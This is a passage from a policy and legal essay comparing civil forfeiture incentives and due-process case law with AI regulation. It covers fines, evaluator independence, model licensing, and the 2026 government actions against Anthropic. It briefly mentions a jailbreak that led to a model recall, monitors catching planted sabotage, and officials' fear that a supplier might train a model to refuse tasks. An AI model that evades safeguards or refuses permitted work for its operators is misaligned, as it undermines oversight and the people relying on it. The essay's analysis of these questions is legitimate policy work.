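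A shortage of money may also affect whom police arrest. Makowsky and colleagues studied arrests in 36 states from 2002 to 2012, comparing states where police kept more than half of what they seized with states where police kept less. They reasoned that a need for revenue should affect drug arrests more than burglary arrests, because police usually hear about a burglary from its victim but decide for themselves how hard to look for drugs. As local deficits grew, drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people rose in the first group of states relative to the second. Drug arrests of white people showed no such difference. Drink-driving arrests followed the same pattern, but arrests of Black and white people for violent crime did not.

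Makowsky and colleagues' figures suggest that as deficits grew, arrests of Black and Hispanic people mostly held steady where police could keep the money they seized and fell where they could not, though the researchers describe this as an increase in arrests. Only about a tenth of the observations come from states where police kept less, so the result depends on a few places.

Kelly found in his 2019 study that a one-point rise in local unemployment went with a nine-point rise in equitable-sharing seizures. In his 2021 study of Arizona, Hawaii, Iowa, Michigan and Minnesota, a one-point rise went with 11 to 12 percent more forfeiture. Unemployment could also change how much crime there is to find, so these results do not prove a motive. Together, though, the studies are fairly strong evidence that money affects where police look and which law they use.

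### Whether forfeiture reduces crime

Supporters of forfeiture can reply that Congress intended the money to change how police work. If forfeiture reduces crime, it may make sense to reward police for using it.

Kantor and colleagues used the 1984 Act to test this. The Act made little difference to police in Texas, Florida and Georgia, where state law already let them keep a large share of forfeited property, but a big difference in California, Illinois and New York, where they had kept nothing. After the Act, crime fell by about 17 percent in places where the federal programme let police keep more than state law had. Most of the fall was in property crimes such as theft and burglary, which make less sense for a thief who expects to lose the proceeds.

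Drug arrests rose by about 37 percent. Deaths on the roads also rose, apparently because police spent less time enforcing traffic laws.

The comparison assumes that crime would otherwise have followed similar trends in both groups of states. That is a big assumption for the 1980s, when crack cocaine reached different cities at different times, but the comparison is still serious evidence in forfeiture's favour.

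Neither of Kelly's studies found that more forfeiture money helped police solve more crimes or reduced drug use. He and Kantor's team could both be right, because the reward may have had a large effect in 1984, when it was new to police, while small increases in it may have almost no effect now.

New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture in 2015 and stopped police from keeping the proceeds of criminal forfeiture. A study that Kelly summarizes compared the state with Colorado and Texas and found no meaningful rise in crime or fall in arrest rates, though a study of one state could easily miss a small effect. Albuquerque also kept its vehicle programme going until a federal court ruled against it in Arlene Harjo's case, partly because the programme depended on money from its own forfeitures.

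### Cash seizures at airports

The inspector general's 2017 review found that the DEA could link only 44 of 100 cash seizures to a criminal investigation, arrest or prosecution. Its staff picked seizures that seemed likely to raise civil-liberties concerns, with no warrant and no drugs present, so the figure does not describe DEA seizures in general. Officers made 85 of the 100 seizures at places such as airports, stations, parcel centres and roadsides. In 79 of those, they acted on what they saw at the time, without earlier intelligence about a specific drug crime.

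HuffPost's *DEA Takes Billions In Cash From People Not Charged With A Crime* reported that the Justice Department's Criminal Division objected to the review and called forfeiture a "vitally important law enforcement tool". Kenneth Blanco, the division's acting head, said that 81 of the 100 seizures "were likely" tied to a criminal investigation, according to *DEA seized $3.2 billion in cash from people never under investigation*. The DEA could verify that tie for 44 of them, which does not directly contradict Blanco's figure. But an agency that defends its seizures as part of criminal investigations should be able to say which ones.

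The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Notification of Concerns Identified in the Drug Enforcement Administration's Transportation Interdiction Activities* (2024) describes an informant at an airline who sent a DEA office the names of passengers who had bought tickets within 48 hours of flying. The office paid this employee a percentage of any cash it forfeited as a result, and the payments totaled tens of thousands of dollars over several years.

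One passenger on a list refused a search while boarding. An officer held the passenger's bag until the passenger agreed, then found no drugs or cash, but by then the passenger had missed the flight. Nobody can calculate how often this happened, because the office kept records only when it seized something. In November 2024 the Justice Department suspended most such encounters unless they were connected to an existing investigation.

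### Fines, fees and contracts in AI regulation

An AI regulator could not easily make money by seizing a model, so fines are the closest equivalent to forfeiture revenue. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives the enforcing agency a share of the fines it collects. Unless another law sends the money elsewhere, it should go to the state's general fund. SB 53's maximum fine is also small, at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. Nobody's salary would depend on winning these cases, although an attorney general might still want to sue a famous company before an election.

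Forfeiture money may encourage police to seize property, but New York's new AI office may have a financial reason to approve models. The amended RAISE Act puts the office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it charge large developers for its costs, much as the department already charges banks and insurers. This spares taxpayers the expense and gives the office a steady income, but an office funded by a few companies may not want to upset them.

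The strength of that pull depends on what triggers the payment. Suppose an office reviews 20 models a year, and its income comes from one of these sources:

| Source of income | If it approves all 20 models | If it refuses 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed annual charge on all large developers | $20 million | $20 million |
| $1 million for each review | $20 million | $20 million, but perhaps fewer applications next year |
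| $1 million for each approval | $20 million | $15 million |
| $1 million penalty for each refusal, kept by the office | Nothing | $5 million |

The federal government has tried a funding arrangement resembling forfeiture with computer chips. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip there if the government got 25 percent. Export controls are supposed to protect national security, but under these deals the government earned money only if it allowed the sales.

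Governments also buy from the companies they judge. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Officials who rely on a model have a reason to hope it is safe. They may also resent a supplier that refuses them something. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A department that judges its own suppliers could be too lenient with one developer and too harsh with another.

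### What drug-review fees did

Drug makers' fees now fund about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. A company generally owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so a refusal does not directly cost the agency money. But the law authorizing the fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry, including target dates for decisions.

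There is little evidence that the fees led to the approval of many more dangerous drugs. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that about 3.1 percent of new drugs approved in the years before the fees had later been withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with about 3.5 percent of those approved in the first eight years of fees. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, they estimated that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of about 56,000 years of life.

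The target dates may have done more harm than the fees. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The FDA disputed some of their data, and the difference may arise because difficult drugs take longer to review. But a 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems. Reviewers who are short of time may approve a drug they would otherwise have questioned further.

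An AI law that lets a developer release its model when officials miss a deadline would put similar pressure on the reviewers. A legislature could reduce that pressure by allowing one short extension if the reviewers give a specific reason in writing.

Reviewers may also think about their next job. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 26 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA and then left. At least 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. This does not show that any of them went easy on a future employer. AI regulators would face the same problem and have fewer candidates to hire, because few people outside the large developers know how to test a frontier model.

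### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on their cooperation, because a company can decide how much private evidence to share and how much of it METR may publish, as Anthropic's redactions in October showed. That dependence did not stop METR from harshly criticizing Anthropic's risk report the same month.

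A funder can also affect what an evaluator discloses. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI prevented it from disclosing this until around December 2024, when OpenAI announced an impressive score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. There was no evidence that OpenAI had trained the model on the problems, but outsiders judging the score would have wanted to know about the arrangement.

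Illinois's SB 315 addresses part of this conflict by regulating auditors' fees and financial interests, but the developer still hires the auditor. An auditor who writes a harsh report will be paid this year but may lose the client next year, which the Act's fee rule doesn't prevent.

The history of bond ratings suggests that who pays an evaluator can affect its ratings, even when it has a reputation to protect. In the early 1970s the rating agency Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in a 2012 study that Standard & Poor's ratings rose after it began charging the companies in 1974, which eliminated the difference.

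### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the best-known test of this problem in 2013. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The rules already included some protections, such as limits on how many factories an auditor could take on and how long it could keep a client.

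The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories for two years. About half the factories, chosen at random, went on hiring and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers made several changes:

- they assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- they paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements without warning;
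- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that only about 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was about 59 percent. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Those who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding better people. The factories also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

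The researchers made the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. The repeat measurements may have been essential, since without them an auditor with a guaranteed fee could invent the numbers without measuring anything.

AI would be harder to check this way, because two competent teams can test the same model and honestly disagree about what it could do, while a technician can simply measure a chimney's emissions again. There are also few qualified evaluators, so choosing one at random offers less protection than it would with dozens to choose from. The method would work best for results that someone can recount, such as the number of planted acts of sabotage a company's monitors caught.

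### The charge of regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. People now call this regulatory capture. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

A large developer could gain from strict rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. It could also gain by helping to write a weak national law that replaces stricter state laws. Critics often accuse companies of seeking both, but evidence for one accusation can count against the other. Anthropic's draft bill, which exempts smaller developers and makes it hard for the government to block a model, fits the second accusation much better than the first.

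The companies that oppose regulation also have interests. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation. The group soon announced a campaign against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

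A company's interest in a bill is a good reason to check the bill carefully, but it does not make the bill wrong. Developers often know which tests are possible and what they cost, so legislators should consult them. Legislators could also ask every company to publish the text it proposes, and have someone with no stake in the result explain who would gain from each clause.

### Safeguards that the evidence supports

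The forfeiture studies are a good reason to keep fines out of the budget of the agency that imposes them. A legislature should also stop the agency from getting the money indirectly. Police used equitable sharing to get around strict state laws, and an AI agency might similarly prefer settlements in which a company pays for the agency's computers or research. Those payments should go to the general fund too.

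Fees seem less dangerous if every large developer pays a fixed annual charge, whatever the agency decides. The legislature, rather than the agency and the companies, should set the amount. The FDA's experience suggests that fees can pay for faster reviews without a large loss of safety, but that a rush of approvals just before deadlines is a risk to watch for.

The evidence from Gujarat supports combining several measures for evaluators. The agency would assign them, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat some of their work. A developer could object to an evaluator that worked for a competitor, but could not choose the replacement. This arrangement would cost more than the Illinois system. If a full evaluation cost $2 million and a second team repeated a tenth of the work at the same rate, the extra check would add about $200,000, which is very little for a company with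 $500 million in revenue.

Evaluators also need to be free to publish what they find. Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how to get round a safeguard or where the weights are stored. But a company that can remove anything it calls confidential could also hide the most embarrassing evidence. An official could compare the full and redacted versions and restore whatever the company had no good reason to remove. The full version should record every test, including those that found nothing. The DEA office recorded its searches only when it seized something, so it could not later say how often it had been wrong.

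## What hearing is owed before or after the government acts

Even an official with no money at stake can make a mistake. Someone about to lose a car, or a company about to lose the use of a model, will want a chance to point out the mistake beforehand, or at least soon afterwards. The US Constitution guarantees some such chance by barring the government from taking "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law".

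Courts have spent decades deciding what that phrase requires when police seize property. They had hardly considered how it applies to AI companies until 2026, when the federal government acted against Anthropic twice in four months.

### The Mathews test

In 1972 officials decided that George Eldridge, who received federal disability benefits, was no longer disabled. They let him reply in writing and then stopped the payments. He could have a full hearing only later. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and set out what judges should weigh:

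- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help;
- what the government needs, including the cost and delay of those safeguards.

The Court thought doctors' reports kept the risk of mistakes fairly low, and Eldridge would receive back pay if he won. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that the family had lost their home in the meantime.

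Suppose police seize a nurse's car because her son had drugs in it. She may be unable to get to work, which is a serious loss. One officer decided at the roadside without hearing from her, so a mistake is quite likely, and a short hearing could expose it. But if the police had to hold the hearing before taking the car, the son could drive it away. On balance, it is better to let the police take the car first and to hear from the nurse within days.

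A developer whose model the government blocks could lose far more money than the nurse, though it could probably survive the loss better. The risk of a mistake depends on how well officials understand the model. If they have misread a test result, the developer might be able to show them the error in an afternoon. The government's need for speed depends on how soon someone could use the model to do harm.

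An example shows why timing matters, though courts do not put numbers on any of this. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day, a hearing would take five days, and half the models officials suspect are dangerous. Blocking the model before the hearing costs the developer $50 million, so the expected loss from mistakes is $25 million. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, and a dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one during those five days. Waiting for the hearing then does $5 million of expected harm, so the hearing should come first. If the chance is 1 in 100, waiting does $50 million of expected harm, and officials should block the model first. The comparison depends on the risk during the five-day wait, which may be low even for a model that is very likely to cause harm within ten years.

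### Houses, cars and yachts

In 1974 the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico seize a yacht without warning its owner, partly because the owner could have sailed it out of reach. The Court treated a house differently in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993). Federal agents had taken control of Good's house in Hawaii without notifying him first, more than four years after police found marijuana there, and told his tenants to pay their rent to the government. The Court held, five to four, that the government must normally give the owner notice and a hearing before it seizes land or a house. A house cannot be moved, and the government could stop Good from selling his by filing a public notice of the lawsuit. The Court also thought a hearing especially important because the government stood to gain financially.

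A model that runs on its developer's own computers is like Good's house in that officials can find it and order it shut down at any time. Publishing the weights is more like letting the yacht sail, since no later order can recall the copies. The government therefore has a better case for skipping the hearing when a developer is about to publish weights. Users of a hosted model could still do harm while a judge hears both sides, but officials could sometimes deal with that by limiting access to vetted customers or blocking one kind of request, much as the public notice would have protected the government's claim to the house.

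Albuquerque seized Arlene Harjo's car after her son borrowed it and drove drunk. She got a hearing, but a city official ruled that she should have foreseen his drunk driving. In *Harjo v. City of Albuquerque* (2018), the federal judge James Browning found two constitutional faults in the city's forfeiture programme. First, the people who ran it could spend the money it raised with little oversight, which created a realistic possibility that the prospect of money would distort their judgment. Second, the city made owners prove their innocence. Browning applied the *Mathews* test to that rule and concluded that it created too great a risk of taking cars from innocent people.

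*Harjo* is hard to reconcile with *Bennis*, in which the Supreme Court held that a state need not protect innocent owners at all. If a city may take an innocent owner's car, it is not clear why it can't ask her to prove her innocence. The best answer is probably that once a city promises to spare innocent owners, its procedure has to be reasonably good at identifying them. Judge Browning's decision in *Harjo* does not bind other federal judges.

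The Supreme Court's latest ruling on forfeiture hearings gave owners less than they wanted. In 2019 Alabama police seized Halima Culley's car after finding her son with marijuana in it. They also seized Lena Sutton's car after a friend who had borrowed it was caught with methamphetamine. Alabama filed forfeiture cases within two weeks. Both women eventually won as innocent owners, but Culley was without her car for 20 months and Sutton for more than a year. They argued that the Constitution entitled them to a quick preliminary hearing on whether the police could keep the cars until trial.

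In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Court ruled six to three that owners have a right to a timely forfeiture hearing but not to an extra hearing before it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the majority opinion. To decide whether a hearing is timely, judges consider how long the delay was, why it happened, whether the owner asked for a faster hearing and how much the delay hurt the owner. Neither of the women who sued had pressed for an early trial.

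Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Clarence Thomas, agreed with the result but doubted that modern civil forfeiture is constitutional, for much the same historical reasons that Thomas had given in *Leonard*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissented. She would have let lower courts apply *Mathews* to each state's system, because police keep much of the money and waiting is a hardship for many owners. Although the owners lost, five of the nine justices expressed serious concerns about forfeiture.

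Under *Culley*, a judge might find that one timely hearing is enough for AI companies too. Losing a car for 20 months is a hardship, but a model kept off the market that long may be worthless by the end, so a hearing held soon enough for a car owner could easily come too late for an AI company.

### Why software may get more protection than cash

Courts give the government much less freedom to act first when it restricts speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema manager was convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a censor must prove that a film is unprotected, must quickly either license it or go to court, and must get a prompt decision from a judge. Cristal Starling lost her $8,040 for missing a deadline, but under *Freedman* a censor who misses one has to let people see the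 film.

*Speiser v. Randall* (1958) explains why the burden of proof matters especially for speech. California offered veterans a tax exemption but made them swear they did not advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Lawrence Speiser, a veteran and civil-liberties lawyer, refused. The Court assumed that California could deny the exemption to people who engaged in criminal advocacy, but held that it could not make veterans prove they had not. Some veterans would be unable to prove it, and others would avoid lawful speech that came close to criminal advocacy.

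Similarly, a developer that must prove its model will never help someone make a weapon has a reason to make it refuse ordinary questions about vaccines too.

Whether these cases apply depends on whether a model is speech. Mark and Scher think some parts of a model probably are speech and others are not (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025). Alex Mark was a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt dangerous AI development. They support licensing, so they had a reason to look for a form of it that courts would uphold. MIRI cautions that the project was outside its team's expertise and is only a starting point (Mark, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, 2025).

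| Part of a model | Speech, in Mark and Scher's view? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training and inference algorithms | Probably | Engineers write them, read them and discuss them with one another |
| Weights | Probably not | They instruct a machine, and nobody communicates ideas by discussing trillions of numbers |
| Text that a person uses a model to write | Probably | It amplifies the person's own speech |
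| The model as a speaker in its own right | Not at present | No court has given such rights to an individual non-human |

The argument for distinguishing algorithms from weights relies on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his source code was protected because cryptographers use code to exchange ideas. The court did not extend the ruling to object code, the version that only a machine reads, and it later withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The law is still unsettled. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

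Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that courts will protect models and to design the licence accordingly. The licence would need clear standards for approval, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify a refusal. They also expect the developer to demonstrate safety before it gets the licence. These two duties are compatible if the developer must produce the evidence and the government must then persuade a judge that it is inadequate. A court that applied *Freedman* in full might well strike down a law that refused a licence whenever the evidence was evenly balanced.

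A court might not go that far. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sex-related businesses, the justices could not agree on how much of *Freedman* applied. The narrowest opinion in the majority required prompt decisions and access to a court, but did not require the city to go to court and prove its case. The justices who joined it reasoned that the city was not judging particular films or books, and that a business with its livelihood at stake would sue if it had to. A large AI developer would probably sue too. Mark and Scher note that a licence needs none of these safeguards if it regulates only the time, place or manner of speech.

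A test for dangerous biological instructions is harder to defend on that ground, since the tester has to read what the model writes. If a judge decided that the law targets content, the government would have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which Mark and Scher think it could do. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect judges to accept the danger of biological weapons more readily than the danger that humans will lose control of AI, which judges may find too speculative.

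To ban the publication of research, the government would have to meet the hardest test, proving that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It met that test in 1979, when a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

### Whether refusing a licence takes anything away

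A developer that has never had permission to release a model may not be losing any property when the government refuses permission. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin university declined to renew a lecturer's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that the lecturer, David Roth, had no right to a hearing because he had only hoped to keep the job. To have a property interest in a benefit, a person must have "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to it.

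The wording of a licensing law could settle this for AI. A developer whose model meets the law's listed conditions has a much better claim to a licence if the agency "must" license any such model than if it "may" do so when it sees fit, which leaves the developer with only a hope of approval. The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether a first-time applicant can be entitled to a licence, though several appeals courts have held that one can. Mark and Scher recommend that the law specify when the entitlement starts, since a developer may spend heavily before it begins training. They also suggest licences that lapse unless the developer renews them, so that nobody acquires a permanent right.

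A licensing law would take away developers' current freedom to release models, but legislators do not owe each company a hearing when they change the rules for everyone. The right to a hearing arises when officials apply the rules to a particular company. The speech cases are more useful to an applicant, because the manager in the Baltimore film case won even though Maryland's censors had never approved the film.

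Revoking a company's licence is clearly a loss to the company. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers involved in accidents unless they posted security for the damages. The Supreme Court required the state to hold a hearing first on whether the driver might be at fault. But the Court later let Massachusetts suspend a driver's licence immediately for refusing a breath test and hold the hearing afterwards. A legislature could argue by analogy that a developer that refuses to let evaluators test its model should lose its licence immediately.

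In a real emergency, the government may act against almost anyone before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize and destroy food they believed was rotten and leave the owner to sue later. Stopping a model that is helping someone make a weapon would be at least as urgent. But officials judging a model may have only a disputed test result, whereas Chicago's inspectors could look at the food.

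The people who use a model would probably get no hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped paying for care at a nursing home, which meant residents would have to move. The Court held that they had no right to a hearing because the government had acted against the home and the harm to them was indirect. The harm to a hospital that relied on a blocked model would be indirect in much the same way.

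### The supply-chain designation

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The following account relies mainly on Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

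On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it provide its models without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, also on social media, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company.

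The paperwork came later, in a four-page memo by an under secretary, Emil Michael, dated March 2, and Hegseth's formal determination, dated March 3. Anthropic received a letter on March 4 giving it 30 days to appeal, but did not see the memo until it sued. On the morning of March 4, Michael also emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems because an "adversary" might sabotage them. He must consult procurement officials, put his reasons in writing, find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and notify Congress. He does not have to hear from the company, presumably because Congress expected most targets to be foreign. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering risks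 from "any person". It normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but lets officials act first if national security is urgently at stake.

Anthropic sued under the first law in California and under the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days after the company sued. It blocked the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. It did not require the department to use Claude or stop officials from lawfully switching to another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

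On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated due process, even though a company has no general right to a government contract. The designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation and, together with the directives, had removed its right to compete for federal work. Courts treat that combination as a loss of liberty. In February Hegseth had told the company what he might do, but nobody had given it the factual basis for calling it a risk.

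A hearing in February could have exposed a mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The company gave evidence that it could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. The government offered nothing to contradict this evidence and stopped defending the memo's claim in court.

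Officials may still act first when delay would defeat their purpose, such as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money. Lin found no such urgency. Secrecy did not explain the lack of notice either, since the government later put its whole record on the court's public docket. Anthropic also pointed out that the government planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

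The burden of proof was different for each claim. Anthropic had to persuade Lin, under a standard that favours officials, that Hegseth had misused his powers under section 3252. For its claim of retaliation, it had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The burden then moved to the government to prove that it would have done the same without that criticism. The government failed to prove this, partly because Hegseth and Trump had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology when they announced the measures.

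### The government's case and the D.C. Circuit

The government had a serious argument, and other judges were more receptive to it. An army doesn't have to buy weapons from a company it distrusts, especially during a war. Nobody can fully inspect a large model, so a supplier with strong views could train the next version to refuse certain tasks without the buyer knowing. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

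In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. The judges still thought the case difficult. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that one of the questions they mentioned was what sort of urgency would justify "truncated statutory procedures".

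The court ruled for the government on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary and authorized by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that Hegseth had violated neither the Act nor the Constitution. In its view, a supplier can be a risk without bad intentions, because what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does it.

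Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress was concerned with deceptive and subversive acts. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department finds too restrictive. CCIA agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), though it is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

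The two rulings can partly coexist because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work, but Lin rejected the much wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The rulings are harder to reconcile on due process. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing among other things that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because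 since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

### The order of June 12

The Commerce Department's order was closer to a seizure, since it affected products the public was already using. It arrived by letter on Friday, June 12, covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and led the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 everywhere.

Officials did not disclose the letter, their evidence or the law they were using. Anthropic said only that the letter cited "national security authorities". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that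 sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. It had never used one this broadly, and the two models had not been under export controls before.

The dispute was about how much a jailbreak mattered. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow, created no greater risk than other models on the market, and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

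Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and officials did not hold to their demand for a guarantee against every jailbreak. The company recovered its models on June 30 by satisfying officials in private rather than persuading a judge.

The government had good arguments for what it did. A public explanation of the jailbreak could have taught other people to use it. A large and technically competent company had warned officials, and waiting for a hearing would have left the model available to anyone who already knew the method. Officials withdrew the order once Anthropic had fixed the problem, so the loss was temporary. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that strongly criticises the administration's AI policy, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

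But these arguments justify only delaying a hearing, not denying one. Commerce could have sent Anthropic a confidential statement of its reasons with the letter and let the company respond before a neutral official within a few days. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said, the models might have been available again within a week.

A lawsuit would not have helped much. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Even if it had sued on June 12 and won an injunction as quickly as it did in March, it would have regained its models only on June 29, one day before the government gave them back.

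### When the government only asks

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 after a government request, not an order. It told officials which partners would have access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". On July 8, *Axios* reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export order, this request and the secret testing framework together amount to a licence, although Executive Order 14409 disclaims any intention to create one. He worries that an administration could favour friendly companies or secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics.

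The charge of licensing seems mostly right about the effect, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose two products will think carefully before it refuses a request. It is less accurate about the procedure, since an ordinary licence has conditions, a deadline and a written decision. OpenAI may also have agreed partly because it shared the government's concern, and it got its full release within two weeks.

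An informal request is difficult to challenge in court because there is no decision to appeal. The best precedent for a developer is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission wrote to distributors, listing books it considered unsuitable for young people and mentioning that it could recommend prosecution. A distributor stopped selling the books, and police officers visited to check. The Supreme Court treated these supposedly voluntary requests as censorship. A developer would have to show a similar threat. If it had already agreed to the request, it would also find it hard to explain why it now objected.

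Conner would give the executive a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to a court and perhaps a congressional vote to override the decision. Disclosure would probably be the most useful of these safeguards, because a company cannot respond to the government's reasons without seeing them.

### How close these actions come to a seizure

In both cases the government acted first, as police do with a car, and left Anthropic to bear the loss while it argued. The main differences are in who had to go to court and what the government got:

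| | Car taken under the main federal forfeiture law | Supply-chain designation | June export order |
|---|---|---|---|
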